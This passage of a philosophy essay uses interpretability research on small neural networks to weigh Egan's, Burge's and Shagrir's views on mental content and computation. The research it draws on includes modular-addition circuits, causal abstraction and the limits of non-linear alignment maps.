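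This version can answer some of Egan's complaints. Burge no longer needs to find content in a zero-crossing, because he can treat the earliest stages of vision as sensitivity rather than perception. The road network probably does not perceive anything by this standard either. It flags a crack when the input is (0.9, 0.3, 0.9). If a cloud halves the light, the input becomes (0.45, 0.15, 0.45) and the activation falls from 0.4 to 0.1, which is not above the threshold, so the network does not flag the same crack.

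But constancies do not distinguish P from her duplicate, because a constancy is a capacity of the visual system, and she and her duplicate have the same visual system. The demand for accuracy does not rule out Segal's reading either. If P's state represents a thin dark mark, then in both surroundings it is accurate and bears the right relations to such marks. So Burge still needs a reason to prefer the more specific content.

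### What would decide between the readings

We probably cannot settle the matter from Marr's own words. According to *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, he never gave a systematic account of the computational level, and philosophers have interpreted it in radically different ways. He did say that it covers both what a system computes and why. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argues that the "why" part explains the theory's choice of function by showing that relations among the representing cells resemble mathematical relations among the things they represent.

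If Shagrir is right, Egan cannot easily treat facts about the world as mere exposition. But Burge's conclusion would not follow, because, as Francescotti points out, a theory can use such facts without sorting states by them. For example, the relation between the doubling cells resembles that between width and depth on one kind of ground, and that between width and height on the other. The "what" is the same in both places but the "why" is different, and it remains open whether the cells are in the same kind of state.

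A generalization that holds of everyone who sees cracks as cracks, whatever their eyes and brains are like, would not help Burge either. Individualists already allow psychologists to group creatures that differ internally, so he needs a reason to separate creatures that are internally the same. P and her duplicate respond to every pattern of light in the same way, so the more specific contents can explain only why P's state is usually right about shadows and her duplicate's about cracks.

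So the choice depends on whether a theory of vision must explain how vision gets things right, and whether describing the mechanism and the surroundings separately would explain this just as well. Egan reaches a similar view at the end of her 1991 paper. She expects psychologists to sort states individualistically when they are describing the mechanisms behind an ability, which she thinks was Marr's aim. She expects them not to when they take the ability for granted and are explaining what people do in a particular setting, as social psychologists do.

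An edge-detecting unit in a trained vision network is in much the same situation. Networks that learn to classify photographs usually develop early units that respond to a step in brightness at a particular angle, although nobody designs them to. Training fits the weights to images where such steps often mark the boundaries of objects, but no weight explicitly represents this regularity, just as nothing in the brain has to explicitly represent that most objects are rigid. An engineer can copy the unit into a system that reads X-rays, where many of the steps come from bones, and it will respond to the same patterns of pixels. This gives Burge the physical duplicates that step 4 requires. We can also count how often a step marked a boundary in the training images, which we cannot do for what P's ancestors saw. But the count does not settle whether the unit represents a boundary, a step in brightness,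 or nothing at all. Egan could still describe the unit by the arithmetic it performs, Segal could give it a content general enough to cover both photographs and X-rays, and Burge would need to show that training on photographs gives it a more specific one.

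## Egan's view that the theory is mathematical and the worldly meanings are a gloss

Egan answered Burge by treating Marr's theory of vision as a theory about a mathematical function, and talk of edges and surfaces as only a way to make the theory easier to follow. She has since extended this view into a general account of explanation in the sciences of the mind. In a function-theoretic explanation, as *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* describes it, the theorist first proposes that a system computes a certain mathematical function, then explains why computing it in the system's normal environment amounts to exercising the capacity under study.

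One of her examples is the Tunisian desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then finds its way back to its nest. C. R. Gallistel explained this in 1990 by proposing that the ant computes the displacement from wherever it is to the nest. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 meters east, 40 north and 10 west. It is now 20 meters east and 40 north of the nest, so it has to go 20 meters west and 40 south, which is about 45 meters in a straight line. The calculation gets the ant home only if nothing else moves it. If someone picks it up and puts it down 10 meters farther east, the same calculation will take it to a spot 10 meters east of the nest.

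The brain also has to keep track of where the eyes are pointing. Sebastian Seung and colleagues proposed that it does so with an integrator, a mechanism that adds up a quantity over time. An eye that turns at 200 degrees a second for a twentieth of a second moves 10 degrees, so an integrator that receives the speed can supply the new position.

Neither function is specific to ants or eyes. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan compares a person reaching for a cup with a mariner looking for buried treasure. Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise theorize that the brain subtracts the hand's position from the cup's. If the hand is 10 centimeters to the right of a reference point and 20 in front of it, and the cup is 30 to the right and 50 in front, the hand must move 20 to the right and 30 forward. A mariner who is 10 kilometers east and 20 north of her home port, and knows that the treasure is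 30 east and 50 north of the port, does the same subtraction and sails 20 east and 30 north.

Egan thinks such descriptions explain so much because they don't depend on the setting. Mathematicians already understand integration and vector subtraction, so a theorist who recognizes either one in measurements of a system can predict how it will respond to untested inputs.

### Mathematical content and worldly content

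Egan's definition of computing is much like Morton's. In a system that adds, for example, the states that stand for n and m cause the state that stands for n + m. The physical states are the vehicles, and the numbers are their mathematical contents. Worldly contents, which Egan calls cognitive contents, are things like the position of a cup or an edge in the scene.

Egan sets her view between two others. Fodor and many others hold that a mental state's worldly content is essential to it, so that a state with a different content would be a different kind of state, and that some natural relation, such as a causal one, determines what each state is about. Noam Chomsky holds that scientists who write about "representations" of edges or noun phrases are not talking about a relation to anything. Egan agrees with Chomsky that worldly content is no part of the theory, but thinks he can't simply discard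 it. The capacities that need explaining, such as seeing what is where, are ways of representing the world, so something has to connect the theory to those capacities.

Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which grew out of her Jean Nicod lectures, develops this position. Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes it as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about representation. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan makes three claims: calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between it and what it is about; a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none; and people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

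On Egan's account, a complete computational theory specifies the function, the algorithm, the structures it operates on, and how neurons realize all of this. It also has an ecological component, made up of general facts about the normal environment, including reliable correlations between things in the world and internal states. The theory of Marr's filter thus includes the fact that sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the boundaries of objects. Egan thinks such facts are enough to explain why the filter helps people see, and she treats the claim that a state *represents* a boundary as part of the gloss.

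The gloss links the causal processes in the theory to the capacity as people ordinarily describe it, and it lets a theorist sort those processes into successes and mistakes. If edges normally cause a certain state, she can say that the state represents an edge, and that the visual system has made a mistake when something else causes it. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, a critical comment on the book, Mace and Roskies mention two more uses: picking out the part of a causal chain that matters for the scientist's purposes, and holding a place for future discoveries.

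One state can have several glosses, since the choice of gloss depends on its purpose. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies and mostly food. In a discussion of the précis, Egan said that a theorist might interpret the frog's state as meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether she wants to explain the frog's place in its habitat, its survival or the workings of the mechanism. If this is right, Burge's claim that P's visual state represents a shadow does not really compete with Segal's claim that it represents a thin dark mark.

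Mathematical contents resemble the narrow contents that Fodor was looking for, and they are much easier to put into words. The two road networks compute the same function of three pixels, so an activation of 0.4 stands for the number 0.4 in both. "Crack" and "shadow" are glosses, and the facts about what the thin dark lines on each road usually are belong to the ecological component. But numbers aren't about roads, so mathematical contents can't vindicate explanations by beliefs about the world, which is what Fodor wanted narrow contents to do. Egan herself sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", because the interpretation follows from describing the mechanism as computing a function.

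### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm of a trained neural network in mathematical terms. They trained small transformers, the type of network chatbots use, to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

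The main network turned each input number into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. It combined the two embeddings in a step called attention, passed the result through 512 units, scored each of the 113 possible answers, and output the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network soon got all the training pairs right while still failing on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

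Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds by rotating points on circles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm for inputs a and b has four steps:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for b.
2. Combine them to get the point for the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
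3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Do this for several values of k and add up the results to get the score for c.

The cosine in step 3 has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer. The network needs more than one circle because 113 points on a circle are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The trained network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Answers that are close together on one of these circles are usually far apart on others. For an answer that is too high by one, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2, whereas the right answer gets 5. (The actual network weights the circles somewhat differently.)

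Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. Ten weighted sums of the units' activations closely matched the cosines and sines from step 2, and a single wave accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in each. Waves of a single frequency mostly explained the activations of 433 of the 512 units.

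A pattern can exist inside a network without affecting what the network does, so the interventions are stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's loss, a measure of its error, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70 percent when they removed everything except those five. Deleting the ten weighted sums from the activations raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

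These tests show that the waves matter but don't establish every step of the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon found evidence of a different way to carry out step 2 in networks whose attention step gave equal weight to both inputs. They called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the center to 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5, because both pairs add up to 6. So the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint lies on.

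This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. More generally, the score for c in the Pizza is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), so the right answer gets a lower score when the inputs are farther apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of the embeddings in a network of this type, this formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula accounted for 75 percent. The network got 32.8 percent of the answers right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

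More recent work has challenged the idea that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for different kinds of network. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a trained Clock network and a trained Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They found that the inputs to the units formed nearly identical discs in both, of the kind produced by adding two points on a circle, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The dispute is mainly about step 2, since both algorithms end by comparing the angle for a + b with the angle for each c.

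### How well Egan's account fits the network

The researchers disagreed about the algorithm and argued over waves, midpoints and scores, but none of them needed to know what the numbers represented. A network that adds modulo 12 could be used to work out when a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end, or in which month a three-month loan starting in October will fall due. The answer is 1 in both cases, and the algorithm could be the same. This is what one would expect if the theory is mathematical and "hour" and "month" are glosses.

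But addition is an easy case for Egan, because the capacity is already mathematical. We don't need facts about light or roads to connect what the network computes with what it was trained to do. For the same reason, naming the function explains very little. Saying that an ant computes a vector to its nest partly explains how it gets home, but saying that the network computes sums only repeats that it adds. The algorithm explains the network's success.

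This bears on Egan's dispute with the philosophers known as the new mechanists. Two of them, David Kaplan and Carl Craver, hold that a mathematical model explains a capacity only if its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and the dependencies among its variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Egan objects that this requirement would rule out the theories of the edge filter and the integrator as explanations, since they don't specify which neurons do what. She may be right about those theories, but for the network the requirement seems reasonable, and the researchers went a long way toward meeting it.

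Michael Kirchhoff has accused Egan of mistaking the computational model for the system it describes. He defends the charge in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* but notes that she denies it. The model and the system do differ, and in the network's case we can measure the difference. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the cosines from step 3, the loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the model adds slightly better than the network does.

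Researchers have extended the analysis to other operations, such as combining permutations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyzes multiplication modulo a prime number, where an earlier study had found waves of all frequencies and no clear pattern. The method is to replace numbers with exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from the first to the sixth are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5. This is correct because 12 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. So if we label the inputs and outputs by their exponents, a network that multiplies modulo 7 is a network that adds modulo 6, though nothing inside it has changed.

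### One gate, two functions

The last example raises a difficulty for Egan, since it seems that the mathematical function itself may depend on how one interprets the system. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, makes the point with a much simpler device, an electrical gate that takes two voltages as inputs and gives one as its output. The output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise. A theorist can let high voltage stand for 1 and low voltage for 0, or do the opposite:

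| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. If low counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are, so it computes AND. Some functions don't depend on the labels. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, point out that a device that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 computes the same function under either labelling.

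Shagrir adds that a theorist also has to decide which voltages to group together. Suppose a gate distinguishes three voltage ranges: low, middle and high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count middle voltages as low, the gate computes AND, because its output is high only when both inputs are high. If we count them as high, it computes OR, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. High stands for 1 in both cases, and only the grouping changes.

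Shagrir connects the first gate to a robot arm. In one setup, each of two sensors sends a high voltage when something touches it, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the other, the sensors send a low voltage when touched, and the arm moves only if both are. He thinks that OR explains the first arm's behavior and AND the second's. The gates are identical, so something outside them must make the difference, and his own answer is what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side. Shagrir (2020), *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, defends the general thesis that such contents help determine what a physical system computes. If he is right, mathematical contents depend on worldly ones, and Egan cannot treat only the worldly ones as a gloss.

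Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that how the gate responds to each voltage is an internal fact about it. The arms differ because their sensors send different voltages, which is a causal fact, not a representational one. She thinks the gate's responses to all voltages settle what it computes, without appeal to meanings.

Her reply works as an account of the arm. An engineer who knows the table and the wiring can predict every movement without saying that any voltage means pressure. But the gate is physically the same in both arms, so if it is an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other, the mathematical content of a high voltage depends on what is outside the gate. This doesn't threaten individualism about whole systems, as long as the wiring is inside the system. Shagrir says one can extend the problem to the entire system, which would be more serious.

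I doubt that the extended problem is serious, at least for devices like the arm. When either sensor is enough, one can say that the arm moves if there is pressure on the left or on the right, or that it stays still if there is no pressure on the left and none on the right. The first description uses "or" and the second "and", but they state the same fact, and both are true of any duplicate of the arm. Egan does have to give up the idea that the system computes one of the two functions *rather than* the other. This would not worry Fresco and colleagues, who don't think such indeterminacy is a problem that needs solving. But they do think that a scientist shouldn't stop at "AND or OR" and should look at neighboring structures to find out which function explains the organism's behavior.

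Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical contents fail tests that philosophers widely accept for any theory of content. One is determinacy, which requires a fact about which content a state has. Another is naturalism, which requires an account of content in terms that natural science could accept. He also proposes an empirical counterexample, in which mathematical contents cannot play the explanatory role Egan gives them. Shagrir reports that Egan, in her book, dismisses deviant interpretations because they explain nothing, and says that mathematical content serves to characterize the causal organization behind a capacity.

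The multiplying network partly supports this answer. Labeling its inputs by exponents can reveal an order in the activations that researchers missed while they worked with the numbers themselves, so there can be evidence for preferring one mathematical description of the inside of a network. But a user who types 2 and 6 and gets 5 is still right to say that it multiplies. Facchin's objection is good if the states are supposed to really have mathematical contents. If those contents are a way of describing causal structure, as the précis suggests, it matters much less that there is no unique answer and no natural relation between a voltage and the number 1.

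### Attempts to put worldly content back into the theory

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards for explanatory content and argues that some worldly contents meet them. On Heemskerk's reading, Egan requires that scientists use the content to say what kind of state they are dealing with, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. Egan also requires that a natural relation, rather than the scientist's convenience, determine that content. Egan would say that neuroscientists describe a state in the brain's face-processing areas as representing a face, rather than two dots above a curved line, because readers will find this more helpful.

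Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. He argues that they identified states by their contents, and that encoding (how neurons respond to faces) and decoding (how one can recover the face from the response) determined those contents. He requires only that these relations narrow the content down enough to explain something, not that they pick out exactly one. He uses "a change to the system itself" to mean a change in what the system does with respect to some capacity, or in how it does it.

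If Heemskerk is right, Egan's claim that worldly content is always a gloss is false. Individualism could still be true, because contents that cannot change without a change inside the system are narrow. To get broad contents from his condition, one would have to say that a duplicate's face areas do something different in a world of lifelike masks because they are not recognizing faces there. Philosophers have long disagreed in the same way about whether Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth do the same thing when they ask for water.

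Mace and Roskies object that scientists cannot find the vehicles without first assigning contents. Experimenters look for neural activity that correlates with something they already care about, such as a cue or a feature of a stimulus. They provisionally say that the activity represents that thing, and then revise both the content and their view of what carries it. The vehicle may turn out to be the rate at which a cell fires, the timing of its firing, or the activity of a whole population. Mace and Roskies therefore think that combining realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content is unstable, and they expect those who try it to end up either realists about both or pragmatists about both.

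In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that experimenters need such variables, and says that the causal relation between a variable and a vehicle is an essential part of the theory. But a state's content depends on the theorist's purposes as well as on the stimulus that causes the state, as in the case of the frog. A provisional content can help someone discover a vehicle without being an essential property of it. Egan adds that scientists want their theories to hold in surroundings where a particular gloss would not apply.

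This seems a fair answer about discovery. It is less clear that it removes the worry about vehicles, because a scientist who has discarded the provisional contents still has to choose between rate, timing and population. The adding network suggests how she might choose. Nanda and colleagues had access to every activation, but they still had to decide which combinations of them to treat as units of the explanation. They picked ten weighted sums because these matched cosines and sines of a + b, then tested the choice by deleting the sums and measuring how much worse the network performed. They therefore identified the vehicles by their mathematical contents, without using any worldly content. It is unclear whether the same is possible for a network that deals with faces or cities.

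In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to Egan's view by drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished explaining something by its causes from placing it among reasons, where one can ask whether a belief is justified. She agrees with Egan that scientific explanations of the mind should mention only causes. But she argues that such explanations then leave out meaning because of the rules they follow, not because anyone has discovered that meanings are less real than causes. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that anyone has to choose between the scientific and the everyday picture. Egan says that ordinary talk of beliefs involves both causes and reasons, since people use it to predict what others will do and to judge whether they are being rational.

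## What a network's weights and activations settle about its outputs

An individualist can make a stronger claim about a neural network than Fodor could make about a person. A network's weights, wiring and input determine its output, except for any random choice at the end, which is determined by the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Different machines may round numbers differently, but that is also a fact about the machine and not about its surroundings. If these facts allow only one output, it seems that no fact about the road could add to an explanation of the road network's flags.

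### Fixing an output and explaining it

This argument works only if whatever fixes an output also explains it completely, and that premise rules out too much. Nanda and colleagues explained a small network's addition in terms of points that rotate on circles. The circles add nothing to what the weights already fix, so the argument would make this explanation as superfluous as one that cites facts about the road, even though it is entirely internal to the network. Even the weights would be superfluous, because the voltages in the chip also fix the output.

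Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causes of what a network does, since vectors, weights and activation functions account for every output. They think researchers can know all this and still not understand the principles behind the network's behavior.

A list of the multiplications in a single run does not show which changes to the input would have changed the output. An engineer cannot tell from the list for (0.9, 0.3, 0.9) that the flag would still have gone up if the middle pixel had been 0.5, but not if it had been 0.7. She can find out by using the weights to run the network again with each new value. She will soon see the pattern with three pixels, but she could test a language model on new prompts for years and still be unable to predict its response to the next one.

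Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt a view of explanation that they trace to the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it, which requires being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Stephen Yablo's well-known example shows why the level of detail matters. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, saying that the flag went up because the activation was 0.4 is misleading when any activation above 0.1 would have raised it.

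So the individualist should make the more careful claim that, although explaining an output means picking out the differences that matter, facts about the inside of the network are enough to pick them out.

### When a simpler algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one, and it allows a fairly exact test of whether one does. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and the variables that depend on it are recomputed. A network is a causal model whose variables include its activations, and an algorithm is a causal model with far fewer variables.

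To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She assigns a group of the network's units to each of the algorithm's variables. The groups must not overlap, and some units may belong to none.
2. For each group, she chooses a map that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable.
3. She checks that two routes lead to the same result. On one route, she intervenes in the network, runs it, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. On the other, she translates the intervention first, makes it in the algorithm, and runs that.

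If N is the network, A the algorithm, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions, the routes agree when

τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. The algorithm is then what Geiger and colleagues call a constructive abstraction of the network.

For the road network, a suitable algorithm replaces h with a variable that has two values, "dark line present" and "no dark line". A dark line is present when the middle pixel is darker than the average of its neighbors by more than 0.3, and the flag goes up when a dark line is present. The map turns any h above 0.1 into "dark line present" and any other h into "no dark line", and leaves the pixels and the flag unchanged.

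Suppose an engineer gives the network an evenly bright patch, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), for which h is normally 0, and sets h to 0.25. The network's flag goes up. The other route is to translate 0.25 into "dark line present" and set the algorithm's variable to that value, which raises the algorithm's flag too. The two routes agree for every input and every value of h, because the flag depends on h only through whether h is above 0.1. The algorithm leaves out the difference between 0.15 and 0.4, which never affects the flag.

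Other maps fail, such as one that counts every h above 0 as a dark line. The input (0.9, 0.65, 0.9) gives h = 0.05, which this map would translate into "dark line present", so the algorithm would raise its flag but the network would not.

The two-valued variable corresponds to a single unit, but a variable can also correspond to a group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, and checks whether the pairs are alike, meaning both match or neither does. One unit computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. Both units are 0 exactly when the inputs match, so together they correspond to the variable "the first pair matches". Two more units do the same for the other pair. If p and q are the absolute differences within the pairs, the network in effect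 outputs max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), which is 0 when the pairs are alike and 0.01 when they are not.

One can test the correspondence between the network and the algorithm by swapping activations between runs. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) gives 0.01, because only the first pair matches. In the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair does not match. If a researcher copies the first two units' activations from the second run into the first, p changes from 0 to 1 while q stays at 1, so the output becomes 0. The algorithm gives the same result, because now neither pair matches. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

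### "Dark line" and "crack"

The test for "dark line present" uses only pixels, activations and flags, although the phrase sounds like a description of the road. An engineer could rename the variable "crack present" or "x" without changing the result. Copies A and B therefore share all their abstractions over any given set of inputs. In Egan's terms, the worldly name is a gloss. Moving from "h is 0.4" to "a dark line is present" gives a more general description of the inside of the network, but not a broad content.

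A variable that distinguished cracks from shadows would need a model that included the road. Suppose the inputs are scenes instead of pixels, and each scene contains a crack, a shadow or a bare patch. Because a crack and a shadow can give the same value of h, no map from h can assign that value to "crack" in one case and "shadow" in the other. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails if one internal state needs two different readings in the algorithm.

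The rule "raise the flag when there is a crack" may still hold approximately. Suppose half the scenes on each road are bare and the other half contain a thin dark line, which the network always flags. On the crew's road, nine in ten of the lines are cracks, so the rule agrees with the network for 95 percent of scenes. On the surveyors' road, where only two in ten are cracks, it agrees for 60 percent. The two copies therefore get different scores, but each score is for the network together with a camera and a road, and only the road differs.

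### The inputs behind a match

Facts about the surroundings can also matter when the inputs are pixels. Exact abstraction is rare in large networks, so researchers usually measure how closely an algorithm matches the network. Geiger and colleagues' measure requires the researcher to supply a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts.

Suppose the crew uses its camera only in full daylight, when the two outer pixels always read 0.9. The flag then goes up exactly when the middle pixel is below 0.6. Over these inputs, a cruder algorithm that checks only the middle pixel matches the network. But at dusk an evenly lit patch might give (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), and the crude algorithm would raise its flag while the network would not. The algorithm's score therefore depends on the mixture of test images, and the weights do not determine which mixture is the right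 one. With ninety daylight images and ten of these dusk images, the algorithm scores 90 percent. With ten daylight and ninety dusk images, it scores 10 percent.

An individualist can reply that we should test every possible input. If each pixel has 256 levels of brightness, there are about 16.8 million triples, which a computer can check quickly. The crude algorithm fails this test and the dark-line algorithm passes it, regardless of which road the camera points at. Exhaustive testing works for the road network but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Nobody expects a simple algorithm to describe what a model does with all of them, so researchers test prompts that people might plausibly write.

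A better reply is that a claim that a network matches an algorithm should specify the inputs on which they match. "On daylight images, the network behaves like the crude algorithm" is true of both copies, even if one of them never sees daylight, just as it can be true that a woman would weigh 112 newtons on the Moon even if she never leaves Earth. A copy's surroundings affect which of these claims are useful, but not whether they are true.

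This seems right, but it means giving up the claim that nothing outside the network can add to the explanation. An engineer can't tell whether the crude algorithm is safe to use without knowing what images the camera will take. That outside fact still adds fairly little, since it tells her which internal description to use, and that description is about the brightness of pixels, not cracks.

### Maps that match too much

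Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has its own group of units. In trained networks, however, information about one thing is often spread across many units, and each unit carries information about several things. Researchers therefore use distributed alignment search, which applies a reversible map to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, and reverses the map. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The map is usually a rotation, which only changes the axes used to measure the activations.

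Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that, if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- every layer could produce any of the outputs, if someone set its activations suitably;
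- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to correspond to the steps of the algorithm;
- the network performs the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable, and show that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers almost certainly meet the condition about telling inputs apart. The condition about producing any output may fail in some networks, though they think it seems to hold in practice.

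If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can in effect look up what the algorithm would compute for that input and select activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. One experiment used a small network trained on a version of the pair-matching task in which each of the four items is a list of four numbers. With rotation-like linear maps, the match with the pair-matching algorithm became much worse in the third layer, as in earlier work, but with more complicated maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even on networks with random weights. However, an algorithm that copies the first item and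 then computes the answer directly stayed near 50 percent with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were not complicated enough for it.

In the other experiment, a language model must complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names, and uses it to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the larger ones had learned the task, but complicated maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to models with random weights. So these matches also occur in networks the theorem doesn't cover, since it requires that the network perform the task.

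This would be a serious problem for anyone who thought passing the test was enough to show that a network uses an algorithm, but it does not help the anti-individualist. Two identical networks match the same absurd algorithms whatever their surroundings. The problem is therefore that internal facts support too many descriptions, not that they must be supplemented by facts about the surroundings.

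One remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the largest model, linear maps improved roughly as the model itself improved at the task, which suggests that they reveal something about the model. But this remedy assumes that networks encode information linearly, and researchers have found cases where they seem not to. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even linear maps may partly learn the task. Without the assumption of linearity, nobody has a principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, which is the dilemma in their title.

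Another remedy is to test whether a map still works on new cases. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the complicated map failed. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. This seems the more promising remedy, since a lookup table should be of little use for inputs it doesn't contain. But some of the complicated maps worked on unseen examples that resembled the training ones, so the strength of this test depends on how different the new cases are.

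### A neuron that does nothing

Restricting the maps to linear ones may not be enough either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that handles singular and plural verbs correctly. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the original and altered models behave identically on every input.

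Suppose the idle neuron is at −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Another direction in the layer is at −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "is" or "are" depending on this direction. A rotation can define a new coordinate halfway between the two. For "The man next to the counter", the values are (−2, −1), and for "The woman next to the counter", they are (2, −1). Swapping the new coordinate from the second sentence into the first adds 2 to both values and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "The man next to the counter are". A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

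Sutter and colleagues call a feature a parasite if it links a direction that distinguishes inputs to another that changes the output, although the model itself does not connect the two. They found such features in real models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model.

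In the imagined case, one can find the mistake by inspecting the network alone, because the idle neuron has no outgoing weights. In a trained network, most units have some connection to the output, so it is harder to tell when two directions are independent, but this is still a question about the network's own computations.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without assuming that one level is the real one, and the best level for a study depends largely on its purpose. A researcher who wants to control a network's outputs may need a different division from one who wants to detect deception. An individualist can accept this as long as each division describes something in the network. This condition matters because,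 in the case of the idle neuron, no research purpose would make it true that the model chooses verbs by gender.

### What researchers can claim from their tests

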